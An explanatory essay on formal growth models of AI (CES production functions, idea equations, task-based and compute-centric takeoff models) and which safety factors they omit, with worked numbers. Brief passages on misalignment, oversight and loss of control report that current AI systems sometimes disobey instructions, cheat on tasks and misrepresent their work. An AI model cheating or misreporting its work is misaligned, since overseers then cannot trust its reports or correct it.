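# What formal growth models of AI leave out that matters for safety

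## What is a growth model of AI, and why use one to think about safety?

A growth model of AI is a set of equations that links people, computer chips and software to how fast an economy, or AI itself, advances. Economists have long used such models to explain why countries grow richer. Over the past decade, they and AI forecasters have adapted them to study what happens as machines take over a growing share of the work, including designing better machines. For safety, the practical questions are how much time people would have between AI that helps with research and AI far beyond any human researcher, and whether people would still be in charge by then.

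Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, with no additional computing power. Other researchers expect progress to level off. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), links the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works and warns that new data may not settle it. Writing the assumptions as equations at least lets a reader find the one that most affects the forecast, change it, and see how much the forecast changes.

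### How inputs combine

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. The inputs might be capital (machines, buildings, chips) and labour, or they might be separate tasks, such as writing code and running experiments. Much depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, and firms respond by using 0.5% more machines per worker, σ is 0.5.

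The usual formula is the "constant elasticity of substitution" function, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use throughout their review of the field. For two equally important tasks, done in amounts x₁ and x₂, output is

Y = (½x₁^ρ + ½x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose both tasks start at 1, so output is 1, and AI then raises the first task to 1,000 while the second stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 2/(1/1,000 + 1), or about 1.998. Output nearly doubles, and a further thousandfold improvement in the first task adds almost nothing. At σ = 2, raising the first task from 1 to 1,000 multiplies output by about 266, and output keeps rising without limit as the first task grows.

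| σ | Output after a 1,000-fold rise in one task | After a 1,000,000-fold rise | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

When σ is below 1, the neglected task is a weak link. Output cannot do without it, so slow progress on that task holds back output as a whole. Growth can still be very large, though. In the row for σ = 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting level, and an economy or a laboratory could change beyond recognition before reaching it. For safety, how high the ceiling is can therefore matter more than whether there is one.

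Trammell and Korinek put σ between capital and labour in today's economy at no more than 1. The value of σ within AI research is much less certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61 for the tasks that make up this research.

### How ideas accumulate

A production function describes a single moment. To describe growth, a model also needs a rule for how technology improves, and most models of AI research take theirs from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

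dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which technology improves. A is the current level of technology. In models of AI, it usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of computing. L is research effort, which may come from people or AI systems. The constant δ (delta) sets how productive a unit of that effort is.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress up by only 41%, because they duplicate one another's work. Economists normally put λ below 1. Trammell and Korinek suggest that it could be higher for AI, because extra resources could go into making systems larger and better integrated as well as adding more of them, whereas extra human researchers can only be added as separate people.

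The exponent β (beta) governs how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λA^(−β). At β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can deliver. The core idea of semi-endogenous growth theory is that research produces progress, but keeping technology growing at a steady rate takes ever more research. The ratio λ/β, known as the return to research, determines how fast research must grow. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that this ratio is about one third for the economy as a whole, which implies that research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year.

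Once AI systems do the research, L stops being a separate quantity. Better software means more research effort from the same chips, L rises with A, and the equation shrinks to

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a constant. The exponent p has a plain reading, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use to organise their whole analysis: when technology improves by 1%, the speed of further improvement rises by p%. Three kinds of growth follow.

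If p is below 1, technology keeps improving but its relative growth rate falls. If p equals 1, that rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so A reaches infinity on a definite date. The table compares these cases when A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Time for A to grow | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
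|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 100-fold | 18 years | 4.6 years | 0.99 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,998 years | 13.8 years | about half a minute short of 1 year |

The first doubling takes roughly as long in every column, so someone who saw only the early part of the curve would struggle to tell which column applied. The value of p can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an acceleration today need not continue, because the underlying elasticities can fall as part of the research process becomes a bottleneck.

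### Why modellers do not believe the infinity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a p = 2 curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without this happening. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI, opens with the story of this prediction.

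Few people who use such equations for AI expect a literal infinity either. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the case with exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process very well until a limit that had little effect early on, such as overcrowding, bends the curve into an S. Physicists likewise treat infinities in their models as a sign that something the equations omit must take over before that point. So a model with p above 1 implies only that progress would be faster than any exponential for some period. That would still be alarming if capability grew by several orders of magnitude during that period.

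Ord also shows that the infinity depends on the form of the equation. Growth that follows dA/dt = A log A eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. A feedback loop in which each round of improvement takes some minimum time also never reaches infinity at a finite date, however large the improvements are.

### Three families of model

In task-based models, output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. Joseph Zeira built an early version in 1998, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the approach, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is usually below 1, which means that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. In Trammell and Korinek's version, each time the share of tasks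 that only people can do halves, there are twice as many workers for each remaining task, so automation at first makes an extra worker more valuable. Economists use these models mainly to study output and wages, and many predict modest growth.

The second family starts from the idea equation and replaces human researchers with AI systems. The research workforce becomes computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so better software enlarges the workforce that improves software. These models are used to study when that loop becomes a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing hardware. An acceleration driven by better software alone is usually called a software intelligence explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to several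 research sectors that help one another and to an economy that funds them. Tadepalli combines this family with task-based models by treating AI research as a set of tasks that AI takes over one after another.

Compute-centric takeoff models focus on the computing power used to train AI. Their key quantity is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a developer triples its chips while better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result, effective compute rises sixfold. Training with more effective compute produces more capable AI, which automates more tasks. That automation attracts more investment and speeds up research on both chips and algorithms. Davidson built the best-known version, the Full Takeoff Model, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*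 (2023) explains that the model borrows from semi-endogenous growth theory to represent progress in hardware and software. The meaning of "effective compute" varies between families of growth models. Tadepalli applies the term to the chips that run AI researchers, whereas Davidson applies it mainly to the chips that train new models.

This third family also supplies the most widely used measure of takeoff speed. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating all of it, or from human level to far beyond. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mostly measures it as the time from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. The report weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary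 changes within a year if they prioritised it.

The measure concerns what AI could do. Davidson calls this capabilities takeoff and distinguishes it from impact takeoff, the speed at which AI changes the world, because regulation or caution could keep capable systems out of use for years. Davidson cares about speed mostly for safety reasons. A fast takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also gives researchers less time to study systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and it gives rivals less time to catch up with a leader, which makes power more likely to concentrate.

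### Ways of leaving something out

A growth model most plainly omits a factor when its equations have no symbol for it. The models of Cunningham and colleagues omit misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, in this way, although theirs is among the fullest accounts of AI improving itself. Their paper, dated September 2026, has variables for research labour, AI capability, data, economic output and three uses of computing power. They discuss misalignment in only two sentences, in a discussion of impacts, where they suggest that misaligned AI might pose bigger risks during an acceleration because safeguards would have less time to catch up. Trammell and Korinek likewise discuss dangerous AI only in a paragraph of their conclusion.

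Modellers can also include a factor but hold it fixed. Tadepalli does this with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers, reasoning that the supply of chips is unlikely to join the feedback loop over such short periods. Cunningham and colleagues hold computing power fixed in their baseline model and let it vary in a later one, where economic output pays for more chips. Holding a factor fixed is often the cleanest way to study one loop at a time, but a fixed factor cannot respond to anything else in the model. If a model sets the share of effort that goes to safety at a constant 10%, it cannot represent a company cutting that share when a competitor pulls ahead.

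The remaining case is easier to miss because the model includes the factor and lets it change, but nothing else depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, split AI capability in two. Narrow capability improves algorithms and so feeds back into progress, while broad capability affects economic output but has no feedback effect; they write in a caption that it "dangles". They use this split to show that AI research could accelerate while the wider economy does not. Li and colleagues include a variable for the ability to oversee AI, which grows as research effort goes into it. In their equations, oversight could improve rapidly or not at all without changing capability, because poor oversight never causes an accident, a pause or a loss of control.

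These omissions are not faults in themselves. Ord gives several reasons why rapid self-improvement would be dangerous, including that a single unaligned AI could corrupt all of its successors, but then sets risk aside to ask which growth curves are possible. Answering that question does not require a variable for risk. An omission matters for safety if including the missing factor would change a safety conclusion, such as how much time people have or whether they can still correct and stop the systems they have built.

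This test can lead to a different conclusion from a mathematician's. As an illustration, which they say is not a forecast, Li and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, with software at first doubling about every 4.5 months. Their basic equation then reaches infinity in just under 17 months. If an improvement takes three months to go into use, the infinity disappears, which is a change in the kind of growth. Instead, the total gain eventually squares about every six months, going from tenfold to a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold. But people could lose control of AI at some finite level of capability well before any infinity, so the disappearance of the infinity settles little about safety by itself.

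If we remove the delay and divert a constant half of the AI workforce to other purposes, including safety research, the equation still reaches infinity. The diversion therefore doesn't prevent an explosion in the model, but it pushes the date back from about 17 months away to about 44. That gives people trying to make such systems safe more than two extra years.

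## What do task-based models predict, and why do many predict slow growth?

Many task-based models predict that AI will speed up economic growth only slowly, because the work people still do limits the gains from the work machines do well. The earliest model had no such limit. Zeira's model of 1998, from which Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), start their own, multiplies the tasks together, which amounts to setting σ at 1. Total output comes to

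Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of tasks that machines perform. If technology A improves at rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α), because extra output pays for extra machines, which produce more output still. With g at 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks and 2% when they do half.

Zeira's model implies that growth rises as automation spreads. Machines took over a lot of work in the twentieth century, yet American growth stayed fairly steady. Acemoglu and Restrepo offered one explanation. In their model, researchers can either automate an old task or invent a new one. If they do both at the same pace, the automated share of tasks stays constant, and so does growth.

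Aghion and colleagues offered another version, which made weak links central to the debate about AI. They set σ below 1 and drew on the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. For example, machines made food cheap, but people did not want much more of it, so spending moved to things that were still expensive to produce. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The human share of tasks falls towards zero, but growth settles at about 2% a year.

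They applied the same reasoning to research. With σ below 1, a one-off increase in automation gives only a one-off gain as long as some research tasks need people, because human researchers remain the bottleneck. Once machines do every research task, technology becomes infinite at a finite date. At σ = 1, an explosion can happen while people still do part of the work.

### Measuring seventy years of automation

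Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this idea, first for American growth since 1950 and then for the future. Their model combines a fixed range of tasks, each labelled i:

Y = Z (∫ c_i Y_i^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i = m_i K_i + h_i L_i

The integral adds up the tasks, c_i is the importance of each one, and Z covers all other influences on productivity. In the second line, m_i is how much of task i a machine can do and h_i is how much a worker can do. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but different tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3.

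A firm automates a task once a machine can do it at least as cheaply as a worker. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and processes ten invoices in that time, or $3 each, while a machine costs $6 an hour and processes one, or $6 each. The firm keeps the clerk. If the machine becomes twice as fast, its cost also falls to $3 an invoice, so the firm can switch but saves nothing at first. The savings come later, because the machine keeps getting faster while the clerk's speed stays about the same.

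Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, its growth equals a baseline plus capital's share of income multiplied by how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the baseline was about −0.1% a year, capital's share averaged 0.35, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This gives productivity growth of roughly 1.2% a year, in line with the official data.

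Jones and Tonetti then calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth in private business would not have happened. Better machines would have made the same tasks ever cheaper, until further improvements added little to productivity. By 2023 capital's share of income would have been almost zero, instead of the actual 42%. In software publishing and retail, stopping new automation in 1987 would have removed at least half of later productivity growth.

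Official statistics do not cover the share of tasks that machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do. It then estimated, about once a decade, how far machines had taken over each task. The average for private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On these figures, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

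Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they don't report how much growth the freeze would remove in that case. The result is less sensitive to σ than to the automation rate. The freeze still removes at least 57% of productivity growth at σ = 0.1, and productivity would have fallen at σ = 0.5.

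### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an equation for ideas like the one in the previous section. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, so the return to research is one third. Research uses a fixed share of the economy's output, which means automating production speeds up research too. New ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more so.

In the slower simulation, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace private business has since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated. In the faster simulation, machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry did. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

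Jones and Tonetti, whose model is known for predicting slow growth, run each simulation under three assumptions about the last tasks left to people. Machines might eventually do everything, people might keep 3% of tasks for ever, or the human share might shrink towards zero without reaching it. In the slower simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything, falls towards 0.5% a year if people keep 3% of tasks, and rises towards 19% a year if the human share keeps shrinking towards zero.

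For the in-between case, they also derive an index of feedback that works much like the exponent p in the previous section, with explosive growth above 1. The index is 2.06 in the faster simulation and 0.95 in the slower one. Their approximate formula for it crosses 1 if σ rises from 0.3 to 1/3 with all else fixed, so a small error in σ could change the predicted growth rate from one that levels off to one that explodes. This would matter little in practice, because with an index so close to 1, their rough formula puts the explosion about 3,000 years away.

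The estimates are still changing. In the January 2026 draft, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people across the industries studied, and in the March version the figure is 3. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that income becomes infinite in about two centuries if machines eventually do everything. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed a fast scenario in which growth reaches 13%, compared with just under 10% in the March version. The slower simulation barely changed. Jones also warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even while they delay its benefits.

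### What happens when some tasks become free

A simpler calculation shows how much these results owe to σ. Suppose AI makes a group of tasks free and unlimited, and let s be the share of total costs that those tasks account for today. Jones and Tonetti show that output is then multiplied by

(1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, the production function sets 1/Y equal to a sum of terms, one for each task, and each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of costs. When a task becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero. Removing a share s of the sum leaves 1−s of it, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). Other values of σ change only the exponent on this factor.

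| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.2 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 38 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 512 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1 billion times |

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer at σ = 0.5 and only about 20% richer even at σ = 0.9. If the free inputs instead made up half of all costs, output would double at σ = 0.5 and grow 512-fold at σ = 0.9. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist blog, 2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, 50% of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2.

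The evidence for a low σ comes mostly from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey that favours 0.3 and newer papers that estimate 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as an upper limit, because firms can respond to cheap machines by giving them more tasks as well as by using more machines on the same tasks. They also note that the share of income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50 million-fold since the 1970s. If σ is below 1, an input's share of income should fall when it becomes much cheaper.

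Other low forecasts start from a count of the tasks AI can affect. In 2024 Acemoglu combined such a count with estimates of the cost savings (a method summarized in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, 2026). He concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimated that AI would raise GDP by a total of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

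Expectations in 2026 are somewhat higher. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual GDP growth, compared with about 2% in official and private medium-run forecasts. Scenarios vary much more widely, and one in Anthropic's economic model has growth rising to 15% a year.

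### The case for faster growth

The table above assumes that once a task becomes free, the people and machines that used to do it add nothing elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, let them move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by 1/(1−s). If 90% of tasks become free at σ = 0.5, output rises 100-fold instead of tenfold. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, it rises about 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Jones and Tonetti let workers move in their full simulations, so the two papers differ less there than their formulas suggest.

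Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as 30% a year or more. A 100-fold increase in output would meet that standard if it happened within about 17 years, but spread over 50 years it would mean growth of just under 10% a year. They also note that "free" exaggerates what AI can supply. If AI added at most nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even if every task were automated. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

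They also prefer a higher σ. The studies they rely on put it between 0.45 and 0.87, and they consider values below a third implausible, which would rule out the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. But any estimate of σ is based on data from machines that could do only some tasks. A computer in 2000 could calculate a payroll but could not do the rest of the office's work, so the falling share of income that goes to computers may be weak evidence about a machine that could do all of it.

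In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) makes the related criticism that Jones and Tonetti's parameters, fitted to more than forty years of data, may not hold once AI arrives. One of Coey's suggestions is to add digital workers to the task equation as a third input alongside capital and labour. Investment could then expand the supply of workers, so slow-growing human labour would hold back output less.

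The blog Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human. It expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. This overstates the case, because σ describes how tasks combine, whoever performs them. If machines did everything, the slowest-improving task could still hold back the rest, and the blog expects energy to become a limit. But full automation would remove the bottleneck that slows growth in Jones and Tonetti's model, because people can build machines much faster than they can raise workers.

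Firms might also reorganise production around a bottleneck. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that the gains from automation depend on how tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as on how many of them AI can do, so the same AI could be worth more after a firm rearranges its work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas make machines better at every task in the same proportion, but Coey points out that a real bottleneck would attract research because removing it would be so profitable. Erdil and Besiroglu add that more capable AI should find ways around obstacles of every kind more easily.

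Jones and Tonetti's model already covers part of this, because it counts a new way of doing an old task as higher productivity in that task. Their example is tilling soil, first by hand, later with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The model cannot represent a firm that finds a way to do without a task, but the critics have not given numbers for how often this happens. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

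### Does explosive growth rest on a knife edge?

Erdil and Besiroglu have another argument for explosive growth, and it does not depend on σ. If AI can replace workers, investment can expand every important input, and output becomes

Y = A K^b

where K now includes AI workers and b measures returns to scale. At b = 1, doubling every machine and AI worker doubles output. Technology A improves too, as the growing economy pays for more research. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating if b plus the return to research is greater than 1. They take 0.32 for the return to research, so any b above 0.68 is enough.

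Samuel Hammond replied in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, that the explosive forecasts are a trivial consequence of how sensitive these models are to b. With technology held constant, they produce steady growth only if b is exactly 1. If b is slightly lower, growth fades away, and if it is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity. Economists have long distrusted models of this type for that reason.

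With a return to research of 0.32, however, the boundary is at 0.68, well below the usual assumption that b is about 1, so a modest error in b would not overturn the result. Hammond's stronger objection is to the figure of 0.32. He expects the return to research to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. As it falls, the boundary moves back towards 1, where a small error in b could again overturn the result. Nobody has measured the return to research when AI systems do most of the work, so there is not yet any data to settle this.

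Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one firm carry over to a whole economy. A pizzeria might get more efficient as it grows, but customers eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with hamburgers. He expects AI to bring a temporary burst of faster growth and struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting long. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI arrives that can do most or all economic tasks.

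### How soon the last tasks fall

Both Jones and Tonetti and their critics agree that output could rise enormously once people are no longer needed for any essential task. They disagree about how quickly the last tasks would go. Suppose machines took over 1% of the original tasks every year, made each one free, and left everyone else to move to the remaining work. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula then gives these growth rates:

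| Share of tasks that machines perform | Years taken | Average growth at σ = 0.3 | Average growth at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 50% | 50 | 2.0% a year | 2.8% a year |
| 50% to 90% | 40 | 5.9% a year | 8.4% a year |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 44% a year | 67% a year |

Growth becomes explosive in both columns, even with the low σ that Jones and Tonetti prefer. But assuming that machines take over a steady 1% of the original tasks each year is generous near the end. In Jones and Tonetti's historical data, machines took over about 1.7% of the *remaining* human tasks each year, so the number fell over time. At that rate, the human share would take nearly 80 years to fall from 19% to 5%, and more than another 90 to reach 1%. Jones and Tonetti expect the rate to rise as automation speeds up research. Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation would come within 30 to 40 years of AI first noticeably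 affecting growth, even if the transition is slow.

If σ is close to 0.9, automating half of today's work would transform the economy, even before anyone knew whether machines could do the rest. If σ is close to 0.3, the economic effect of automation depends almost entirely on when machines can do the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

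## When does automated AI research speed itself up?

AI research is a small part of the economy and happens almost entirely on computers, so companies might automate all of it while people still rewire buildings and care for patients. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), some of them researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say people should take seriously the possibility that companies will automate AI research within a few years.

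In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, because ideas may get harder to find or some part of the research may become a bottleneck. The idea equation from the first section reduces the first objection to a comparison of two numbers.

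### The loop when AI does all the research

The equation was dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), where L is research effort and A is software efficiency. If AI systems do all the research, L is computing power, C, multiplied by A, because either more chips or more efficient software can run more researchers. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

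δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, only A changes. Better software enlarges the workforce, which raises the growth rate by an amount that depends on λ. But it also means researchers have already found the easier ideas, which lowers the growth rate by an amount that depends on β. Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research, r = λ/β, is greater than 1. Adding chips raises the growth rate but doesn't change whether better software then speeds growth up or slows it down.

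The table below shows ten doublings of software efficiency, which together make software about 1,000 times more efficient. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as an estimate of the recent pace.

| λ | β | r | Time for each new doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 32% longer than the last | 17.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the same as the last | 3.8 years |
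| 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 24% shorter than the last | 1.5 years |

The intelligence explosion Good described happens only when r is above 1. At r = 1, progress doesn't accelerate, but software still becomes 1,000 times more efficient in under four years, which might be too fast for people to keep AI systems safe.

The value of r also doesn't measure how much progress would jump when AI first takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write). In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an AI workforce of 20 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues put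 the plausible range for the AI workforce at 2 million to 200 million.

This estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If λ were 0.5, a workforce 1,000 times larger would make progress about 32 times faster, provided nothing else held it back. If r were below 1, the speedup would then fade.

### Efficiency, intelligence and trustworthiness

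Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700. A therefore rose about 700-fold, but a developer who used the whole gain to train GPT-2 with less computing power would not have a more capable model.

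The step L = CA needs a slightly different kind of efficiency, because the size of the workforce depends on the compute needed to run AI researchers rather than to train them. Chan and colleagues consider both. If better software reduces the compute needed to run AI, the same chips can run proportionally more researchers. If it reduces the compute needed for training, the developer can train a more capable model with the same chips, and the modeller has to decide how many old AI researchers each new one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to A, but call the assumption "potentially questionable". Even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in capability would matter more than the equation implies.

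A also doesn't measure whether an AI system is trustworthy. In the equation, an AI researcher that misreports its results adds as much to L as an honest one. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Software efficiency could rise a thousandfold without making it any safer to leave AI in charge of designing its successors.

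### Estimates of the return to research

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast, so researchers can estimate r from past data. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) collects several such estimates from the research group Epoch AI: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for automated problem solvers.

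Eth and Davidson reviewed this kind of evidence in 2025. They allowed for limits on computing power for experiments and concluded that r for AI software today is probably between 0.5 and 2. A companion study by Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought puts the odds that the software loop would accelerate by itself at roughly 50%, leaving aside any human decision to slow it down.

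Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the subfields, the 90% intervals include values below 1. The averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, imply that after about 17 months progress would be ten times faster than today and software more than 300 times as efficient. The example from Li and colleagues in the first section reaches infinity in about the same time, because it starts from a slightly faster pace.

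A λ of 1.40 is reason for caution, because economists normally put λ below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. If effort in neighbouring fields also helped, and grew faster than this count, the estimates of r would be too high.

Chan and colleagues give another reason why r might be lower than these estimates. Researchers made their past software gains while computing power was growing quickly, and some of those gains depend on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance much more in large training runs than in small ones. Similar ideas might help less if the stock of chips were fixed. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways for it to use tools, and including them could raise r.

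The equation itself may also fail at such speeds. Economists have tested it on technologies that improved by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far faster.

### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

The analysis so far assumes that AI does all the research and improves only software. Suppose instead that AI does a share f of research tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1. A 1% larger AI workforce then increases research effort by only f%, and software progress accelerates by itself only if f × r is greater than 1. If r is 1.4, AI would have to do more than 71% of research tasks.

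*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, shows how other feedback loops can lower that requirement. In the paper, better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers, who improve software. Better software then makes it possible to run still more researchers, who work on chips and on technology in general. There is also an economic loop, in which better technology raises output, which pays for more research.

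Their condition for explosive growth combines all these loops. The modeller draws up a grid showing how much a 1% rise in each technology, or in the stock of chips, speeds up the growth of each of the others. A standard calculation reduces the grid to one number, its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops. Growth is explosive if this number is above 1. With only one technology, the number equals the exponent p from the first section.

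A simplified version of the model shows how the loops add up. Suppose λ and σ are both 1, and AI does the same share f of tasks in every kind of research and in ordinary production. The AI workforce is the product of software efficiency, chip efficiency and the number of chips. If this workforce grows by 1%, effort in every kind of research rises by f%, and each technology eventually improves by f/β%.

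- Software has a β of about 1, so it improves by f%.
- Chips have a β of about 0.2, so they improve by 5f%.
- Technology in the economy as a whole has a β of about 3.1, so it improves by 0.32f%.
- Output rises by that 0.32f% plus another f%, because AI also does a share f of production. The extra output pays for 1.32f% more chips.

Software, chip efficiency and the number of chips all enlarge the AI workforce, so the original 1% leads to a further increase of

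f × (1 + 5 + 1.32) = 7.32f per cent

Growth accelerates if this is more than 1%, which happens once f is above 1/7.32. In this version, automating about 13.7% of tasks everywhere is therefore enough, although software research by itself would need complete automation.

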